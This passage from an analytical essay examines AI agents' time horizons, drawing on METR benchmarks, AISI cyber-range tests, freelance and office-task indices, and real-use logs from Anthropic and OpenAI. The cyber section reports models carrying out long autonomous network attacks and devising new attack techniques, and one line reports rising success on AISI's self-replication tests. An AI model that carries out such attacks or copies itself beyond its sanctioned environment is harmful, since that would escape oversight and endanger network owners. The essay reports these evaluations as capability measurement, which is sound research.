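Here t is again the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. An AI system succeeds at tasks of length h half the time, and at tasks of length 2h a quarter of the time. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

We can test the task-length measure using METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and for Claude Opus 4.5, reported by The Decoder.

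| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Ord's rule gives a prediction that is too high every time, and the error is larger for each newer model. A manager who relied on the rule for Opus 4.5 would have assigned it tasks more than three times too long.

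This is probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. If failures were random, six attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found the same pattern across all the models. Repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. An agent's success evidently depends more on which task it gets than on chance.

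The result for Opus 4.5 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because METR's curve has only two parameters. If a model starts solving some very long tasks, the whole curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January 2026 note on limitations, acknowledges this flaw. He would prefer a more flexible curve but thinks the suite has too few tasks to support one.

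Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He estimated 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, compared with METR's estimate of about 15 minutes. He thought METR had calculated the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length, but that users need to know the rate on a random task of that length, which may be unusually hard.

People working with METR replied in the comments that its curve already comes close to the second definition, because it includes the results for both hard and easy tasks. Moss conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly, but not that its figures were right. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Those errors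 are large; one person recalled that where METR had both an estimate and a real timing, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The METR side probably has the better explanation, but the public data aren't enough to confirm this. Even if Moss is right, he projects that a one-month horizon would arrive only 11 to 20 months later, because the error affects the level, not the growth rate.

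METR has no data to re-analyse at success rates of 95% or 99%. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims for AI, complains about this gap in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* because he sees unreliability as the main weakness of these systems. Kwa estimates that measuring such high rates would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, more than the 228 METR had for all lengths combined in January 2026. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of those 300, and if the tasks were too alike, the suite might not include the kind it fails.

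Measuring a 99% horizon would also require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. Otherwise, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero. METR says some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before it is worth automating. For that work, a growing 50% horizon shows progress but doesn't show when automation will become worthwhile.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues the opposite, that METR's measure may understate what AI can do. Because people also fail long tasks, the post estimates the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Human success is a fairer standard than an arbitrary percentage, but the measure is unstable. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the measure depends on where the model's curve crosses the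 human one. When the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. The measure also depends on human failures, which METR considers a poor guide to what people can do. The faster rate is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving more quickly than the usual trend shows.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praise METR's tasks but reject measuring them by how long they take people. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer, and how long a question takes to answer depends on what the person already knows. They think someone could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then depend on which tasks METR happened to choose.

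METR agrees that a horizon holds only for a particular kind of task. Kwa notes that when OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, it found no relation between a job's price and the models' success, even though price ought to reflect the hours involved. He doesn't know why. But on METR's own suite, human time predicts success well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the success rate is flat. Marcus and Davis have a good argument against applying the horizon to work in general, but it doesn't account for the steady growth on one fixed set of tasks.

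Witkin's objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of his evidence from METR. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences from real work:

- Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be.
- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- It rarely has to economise on a scarce resource.
- Single mistakes seldom ruin the result.
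- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them.

The paper also rated the tasks on 16 features that make work messy. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR replies that success rose at a similar pace on the messier tasks, though with more noise. This suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth. But a program can score even METR's messier tasks, so the results may not hold for work that is messier still.

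METR has also checked whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. It asked maintainers to review passing code changes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. They would have rejected about half of them, because the code broke the project's conventions, damaged something else or didn't fix the bug. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, a model would have to pass the tests on every task to get half its work accepted, and its 50% horizon would shrink to almost nothing.

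That estimate is too pessimistic, because short fixes give a model fewer chances to go wrong. Maintainers also send back plenty of people's work for correction, and an agent might be able to correct its work too. Still, the gap is large, and comparisons with the laboratories' own work suggest it is even larger. Naam estimates that METR's 80% horizons are more than 30 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and Google.

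METR doesn't claim that a company can hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take a person longer to fix.

The realism of METR's tasks could affect how fast measured time horizons grow, as well as how long they are. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score. Kwa points out that to make a scorable test that doesn't overstate models' abilities at all, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories build for training, which is hard for a small nonprofit. If the laboratories keep adding training tasks that resemble METR's, horizons could keep doubling while ability in messier work improves more slowly. A similar trend on METR's messier tasks can't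 rule this out, because developers can train models on tasks like those too.

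## Checking the rate in work other than programming

If training on programming tasks explains much of the growth in METR's time horizons, AI should be improving more slowly at other kinds of work. To check this, a forecaster has to separate how capable AI is at a kind of work from how fast it is improving. Suppose the time horizon for some office work is 50 times shorter than the one for programming, a gap of 5.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the office work stays 23 months behind programming. If the office horizon instead takes 20 months to double, the delay gets longer every year.

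### Time horizons across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculates horizons from nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. For many of these, the public data contained only each model's overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own suite, estimates made this way were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

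Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and they doubled every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group. Horizons for computer use, measured on the benchmarks OSWorld (desktop programs) and WebArena (websites), were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the other domains.

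Poor mouse control may explain some of that gap. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at it.

The comparison is good evidence that rapid growth was not limited to software engineering. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because science questions and mathematics contests also have answers that a program can check. METR warned that reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on such benchmarks, and that researchers may build them in areas where they expect progress soon. The comparison mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. On its current measurements page, METR still reports similar exponential trends in other domains and expects horizons to differ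 by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Operating a computer through its screen

By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld. Most of the original tasks take a person only a couple of minutes, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a harder set, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 workflows take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the order through emails and bank records. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

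Workflows have about 27 checkpoints on average. Partial scoring gives credit for each checkpoint an agent passes, while full scoring counts a workflow only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with its longest reasoning setting, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows. Its partial score on the workflows it did not complete averaged about 43%.

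The partial score and the full-completion score can also suggest very different rates of improvement. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of a workflow's 27 checkpoints will fully complete 25% of its workflows. At 98% per checkpoint, it will complete 58%. The same improvement raises the partial score by three points and more than doubles full completion. Full completion is the better guide to unsupervised work, because somebody has to find and fix whatever the agent got wrong.

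According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents were competent at clicking and coding, but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors. The rate of full completion fell towards zero on the longest workflows, though partial scores stayed high.

A single round of results can't give a rate, but METR's shortcut allows a rough comparison with 2025. If we treat every task as having the median length and assume a slope of 0.6, a score of 83.5% on two-minute tasks implies a 50% horizon of about 13 minutes, and 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies about 20 minutes. In March 2025, the horizon for computer use was around two minutes, compared with a typical 100 minutes in the other domains. If it grew from two minutes to between 13 and 20 in 15 months, it doubled about every five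 months.

That is close to the rate for software. METR's software horizon had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026, still at least around 50 times as long as the computer-use horizon. The calculation ignores how much the tasks vary in length, and its starting value could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it does suggest that the two horizons were growing at similar rates.

Later scores will need careful interpretation, because developers can give agents ways to complete tasks without using the screen. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, the agent can also run text commands on the same machine, whereas most of the official runs rely on clicking and typing. A higher score from such a system might not mean it is better at using a screen.

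### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. Cybersecurity overlaps with programming, so this is more a check on METR's measurements than a test of very different work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months and called this an upper bound.

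AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, and leaves out the slower years before, so the change doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over the winter. Then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend, partly because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks took eight hours or more.

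AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. In *More compute, more capability*, it raised the limit to 50 million, and the best 80% horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. The fitted trend for the past year's models became about 60% steeper. If a doubling takes 4.7 months under the lower limit, it would take 2.9 months on a trend 60% steeper.

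A limit on tokens distorts the measured rate. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. It also holds back newer models most, because they make better use of extra tokens. Extra tokens help where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

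An independent study of offensive cybersecurity by the firm Lyptus Research supports the general picture. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found that capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested had a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens. For one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, ten million tokens raised the horizon to 10.5 hours.

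AISI also tests models on whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert around 20 hours. No model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Nobody was defending the network, so these results do not show how the models would do against an alert security team.

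In December, two OpenAI models solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly finished "The Last Ones" in July, but it failed every run on Zero Energy.

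A single pass-or-fail test can't show how much the models improved. The seemingly abrupt jump from no successes to nothing but successes could come from a small gain that solved the one step that stopped the older model. The test was also easier than AISI intended, because a router fault let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Even so, AISI saw the models devise and test new attack techniques, which they had not done on earlier ranges. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration since April 2026 will slow.

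AISI tests models for skills they would need to copy themselves onto other computers. It reports that success rates on these tests also rose rapidly, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index covers work much further from programming, including architecture, animation and audio production. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

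The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about double the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the new results to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher 16.1%.

Better models account for only part of this rise. The newer agents also had better scaffolds, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because its tokens cost more. A doubling time would be misleading here because three more doublings would take the rate above 100%.

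The evaluators set a high standard. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were still too crude for professional work.

The index has no time horizon, because agents' success rate is flat or slightly higher on projects that take people longer. Center for AI Safety researchers note that current models can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional does quickly, but can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. This supports Marcus and Davis's objection that human time is a poor measure of difficulty across different kinds of work. Similarly, METR found that a model that correctly answered 82% of questions about video clips under two minutes still correctly answered 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

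Automated scoring would have badly distorted the rate. The researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave it 8.3%. That is a nearly sixfold improvement by the judge's scores, but only two and a half times by the evaluators'. To judge a project properly, an AI has to open the files in professional software, which agents do badly. GPT-5.5, for instance, supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator could see only by opening the file.

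Even a high score on the index would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The brief already specifies what the client wants, whereas in ordinary work it may take several conversations to find out.

For shorter office tasks, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. But the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it provides little evidence about work such as animation or operating specialised software.

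### Physical work

For a machine that works continuously, the natural measure is how long it runs before a person has to step in. If interventions come at random, Ord's constant failure rate applies, with running time in place of task length. A warehouse robot that needs help every 100 minutes on average has an even chance of running 69 minutes without help and an 80% chance of running 22.

METR used this method for Tesla's driving software and found a doubling time of about 20 months, the slowest in its comparison. That rate may not apply to robots in factories or homes, which do different work and can often stop safely when something goes wrong. METR's methods also cover RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but METR still wanted task-by-task results to test whether longer tasks were harder for the robots. A simulation also can't show how often a real robot needs rescuing.

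Hours without intervention are not directly comparable with METR's software horizons, because a robot vacuum cleaner may run all afternoon without help and do only what a person could do in 20 minutes. A useful forecast about robots would need to specify the work, the pace and what counts as an intervention, including help from a remote operator.

| Domain | Measure | Latest level | Rate | Date of level |
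|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, for comparison | 50% horizon | at least 16 h | doubles about every 4 months | May 2026 |
| Science questions, maths contests | 50% horizon (METR) | 50 to 200 min or more | doubles every 2 to 6 months | July 2025 |
| Computer use, short tasks | 50% horizon (METR) | 40 to 100 times shorter than the row above | similar to the row above | March 2025 |
| Computer use, long workflows | full completion (*OSWorld 2.0*) | 20.6% | – | June 2026 |
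| Self-contained cyber tasks | 80% horizon (AISI) | about 2 h with 2.5 million tokens, 14 h with 50 million | doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026; later models above trend | 2026 |
| Attack on a hardened network | Zero Energy (Help Net Security) | two models succeeded in every completed run | – | December 2026 |
| Freelance projects | automation rate (Center for AI Safety) | 15.8% | up from 2.5% in about eight months | July 2026 |
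| Driving | 50% horizon (METR) | – | doubles about every 20 months | July 2025 (rate) |
| Robots | time between interventions | – | – | – |

*Dashes mark empty cells. Long computer workflows and the hardened network have no rate, driving has no level, and robots have no figures at all. An empty cell does not mean that nobody has measured the quantity.*

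## Measuring how much autonomy AI has in actual use

Most of the rates so far come from tests, where nobody interrupts the agent or needs the result. To find out how much agents do by themselves in actual use, researchers use company logs. From these, they can tell how long an agent ran before it stopped or a person stopped it, whether the user approved each action, and how often the user stepped in. With more effort, they can also work out how long the task would have taken a person and whether the agent finished it without help. Forecasters can compare only this last measure with METR's time horizons, because the others don't measure the length of tasks.

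### How long agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, measured how long Claude Code's turns lasted. A turn begins when the agent starts on an instruction and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed from month to month. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

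That is a doubling time of about three and a half months, but the trend may not be safe to extrapolate, because the longest turns then got shorter again. Anthropic suggested that this happened because the number of Claude Code users had doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people in the data, and because users returning from the holidays had moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation involves a change in the models. The earlier rise had also been fairly smooth, without the jumps at each model release that we would expect if better models were the only cause.

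Data from outside Anthropic show a similar pattern. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code records up to late April 2026 from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The median session lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. The formula for durations can't give less than a minute, so the median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. With Claude Opus 4.6, the longest turns stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they went above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90. Jellyfish thinks people explore what each new model can do until they find a stable range.

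Jellyfish's figures cover different customers from Anthropic's and include time when the agent was idle, so the fact that they are higher is not evidence that run times doubled between January and April. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Agents on long runs spent most of their time waiting when they worked on user interfaces and data pipelines, but were active for more of the time when they worked on login and permission systems.

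Run time doesn't measure how much work an agent did. It can rise because a company's tests are slow, or fall because a new model does the same job faster. An agent that stops to ask a sensible question has a shorter turn than one that guesses and carries on, although most users would rather leave the first one unsupervised.

### Approvals and interruptions

In Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users turned on automatic approval for the whole session in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used the product for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The simplest explanation is that people come to trust the agent, but users who disliked it probably quit long before their 750th session, so the increase may partly reflect who kept using it. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

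Automatic approval measures how much autonomy users grant, but not whether they are watching. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who reviews each action can stop a mistake by refusing approval, while someone who has turned approvals off has to watch and interrupt, so interruptions can increase as autonomy does. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the agent's own behaviour accounted for much of the limit on how long it ran.

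Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in Anthropic's internal use fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At that rate, the number would halve about every five and a half months. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The two results together are much better evidence of growing autonomy than either is alone, because fewer interventions could simply mean that people had stopped checking. However, both results come from a single company's staff, and interventions per session also depend on how people divide their work into sessions.

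Jellyfish measured supervision differently, as the share of a turn during which the user was active. Supervision was low (30% or less) in 9% of ordinary turns but in 83% of the longest ones. Much of this difference follows from turn length, because a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. Long turns added about 11,800 net lines of code on average when supervision was low and about 1,000 when it was high. Jellyfish's records don't show whether users stepped in because the agent was going wrong or because the job needed less code. They also don't distinguish correcting the agent from giving it more information.

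### Why run time is not a time horizon

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It pointed out that METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted less than an hour. It also warned that the two numbers are not comparable, which seriously weakens this evidence. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would have a five-hour horizon and a 40-minute turn even if it had no unused ability.

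Jellyfish infers from METR's seven-month doubling time that agents will run for as long as four hours on one task by the end of 2026. This confuses how long an agent runs with the length of the tasks it can complete, which METR measures by how long they take human experts.

User behaviour is better support for Anthropic's conclusion. Run times rose between model releases, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom than new users did. Both findings suggest that people could get more unsupervised work out of the models they already had, but neither shows how much more. To measure that, a company would need to give the same agent the same jobs under different permissions and compare the finished work.

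For some kinds of work, agents may have no unused ability. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents a great deal of freedom. The agents received the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors, and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer them. The same authors reviewed the agents' resulting papers and rejected both.

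The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the text. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the agents had permission, money and time to spare, so a lack of ability held them back. A forecaster who assumes that people's caution is the bottleneck should check that this is true of the work in question.

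### Task success inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them in their real work. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

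From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate or rule out help, so agents that usually fail at a day's work when left alone could still meet it.

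The company's 18 November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", reports how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with the September ones, which include successes with human help.

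In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. We can estimate a horizon for each month by drawing METR's logistic curve through that month's two success rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

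| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% horizon, from the curve | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, from the curve | about 13 min | about 16 min | 19 months |

*The success rates are OpenAI's. The horizons and doubling times are rough calculations from them.*

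Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, where the data start. Still, in the last two rows, the same agents on the same tasks seem to have improved about as fast as METR's benchmark trend at 50% success but hardly at all at 80%, because the curve became shallower, as METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 did. Results for tasks under an hour would show whether agents really made so little progress on short jobs.

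The success rates behind OpenAI's average also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. Monitoring has the highest rate, but an agent doing it may wait for hours and do little.

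Because of these differences, the average success rate can change even when the agents do not. If researchers give agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks on code for running models, the average is 52%. If the researchers grow more confident and raise the share of coding tasks to 70%, the same agents average 41%. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The published rates understate the improvement if staff moved on to harder work, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid the jobs at which agents fail.

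The classifier could also be wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave Claude Opus 4.8 more than twice the score that human evaluators did. OpenAI's judge was used for a different task and may be more accurate, but it would be useful to have people independently check its verdicts.

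The amount of work that agents do at OpenAI has grown much faster than the length of their tasks. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. iXBT reports that the November figures show a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of running time, which is possible only because people run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four simultaneously, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher's spending, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October. Total use can grow this way without agents working alone for longer, because a researcher can run 16 agents on 20-minute jobs that each involve very little autonomy.

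### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In his essay of 21 November 2026, Naam compared these internal results with the horizons that benchmarks imply. He took OpenAI's data from the November post and Google's from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September. He found that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

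The benchmark horizons in this comparison are estimates, because METR had trouble measuring the strongest models of 2026 directly. Many of those models have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which analysts can convert into hours using the relation between ECI scores and METR's horizons among earlier models. Naam calculated the ratios of 33 and 41 by matching the estimate to the models in the companies' data. He also used the conversion to estimate the longest 80% horizon of any model on 1 September, 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The smaller ratios are fairer, because the larger ones compare one company's models with the best model available anywhere.

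Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI looks reasonable because it is close to the 16 that the rough curve above gives for October. Google's assessment of its own research is also consistent with a low figure. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. But this judgement covers research as a whole, and a company could reach it with task horizons much longer than nine minutes. The difference between 12 and 9 minutes is also too small to rank the companies, which may have chosen and judged their tasks differently.

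Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being clear-cut. At work, as Lee pointed out in April, people may not even agree on whether a task was done well. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks forecasters had to rely on benchmarks when nothing better existed, but should now switch to data from real use.

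### How much of the gap is real

Critics have replied that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is actually in someone else's system, or request a result that the data can't support. Such tasks put a ceiling on the success rate, and an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to a ceiling near 80%. If a share q of tasks is impossible, the agent needs a success rate of 0.8/(1 − q) on the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, the effect on the horizon is as follows:

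| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | correct |
| 10% | 89% | 2 times too short |
| 15% | 94% | 5 times too short |
| 19% | 99% | 32 times too short |
| 20% | 100% | zero |

If just under a fifth of the tasks were impossible, that alone could produce almost the whole gap at OpenAI. It could also explain why the 80% horizon hardly grew, since better models can't complete impossible tasks either. The 50% horizon would then be too short by a factor of less than two. OpenAI could help determine whether the true share is 2% or 19% by having its own engineers attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

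The ECI conversion is a weaker point in Naam's argument, but correcting it wouldn't close the gap. The conversion assumes that an old relation between scores and hours still holds for much stronger models, and an error there could easily make the benchmark estimates several times too long. But the gap would disappear only if the true benchmark horizon of OpenAI's models in late 2026 were about 12 minutes, and METR had already measured 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 without any conversion.

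Others suspect that Anthropic is so far ahead that data from its rivals are misleading about the leading edge. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published results as detailed as OpenAI's. METR conducted a study inside Anthropic in November 2026 and found that the company's models were accelerating AI progress, and Mowshowitz reports that many people revised their timelines in response. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Faster research also doesn't show that agents complete longer tasks unaided. A 33-fold lead would be five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the recent benchmark rate. In early 2026, METR measured a lead of one doubling for Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2.

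Whose working time each source measures may explain more of the gap than any of these replies. METR's human times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the company's code, a task that takes that person 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to somewhere between two and seven, and a modest share of impossible tasks could account for much of the rest. This also assumes that the slowdown METR found is typical of large laboratories.

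Naam is therefore right that nobody should treat a benchmark's 80% horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over. His evidence that real-world progress is slow is much weaker. Changing whose hours are counted would affect the horizon's level but not its growth rate, while impossible tasks would hold down growth at 80% in particular. At 50% success, where both the ceiling and the extrapolation matter less, OpenAI's figures suggest a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than the benchmarks. Both rates are uncertain, because the mix of tasks changed by an unknown amount and the data cover only seven months.

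OpenAI's success rates are a better target for forecasts about real work than a horizon calculated from them. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October 2026, and a forecaster can predict that share for October 2027 without choosing a curve. Predicting the rate for one kind of work, such as the 25% for code that runs finished models, would be safer still, because a change in what researchers delegate would distort the answer less.

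## Projecting the trend forward

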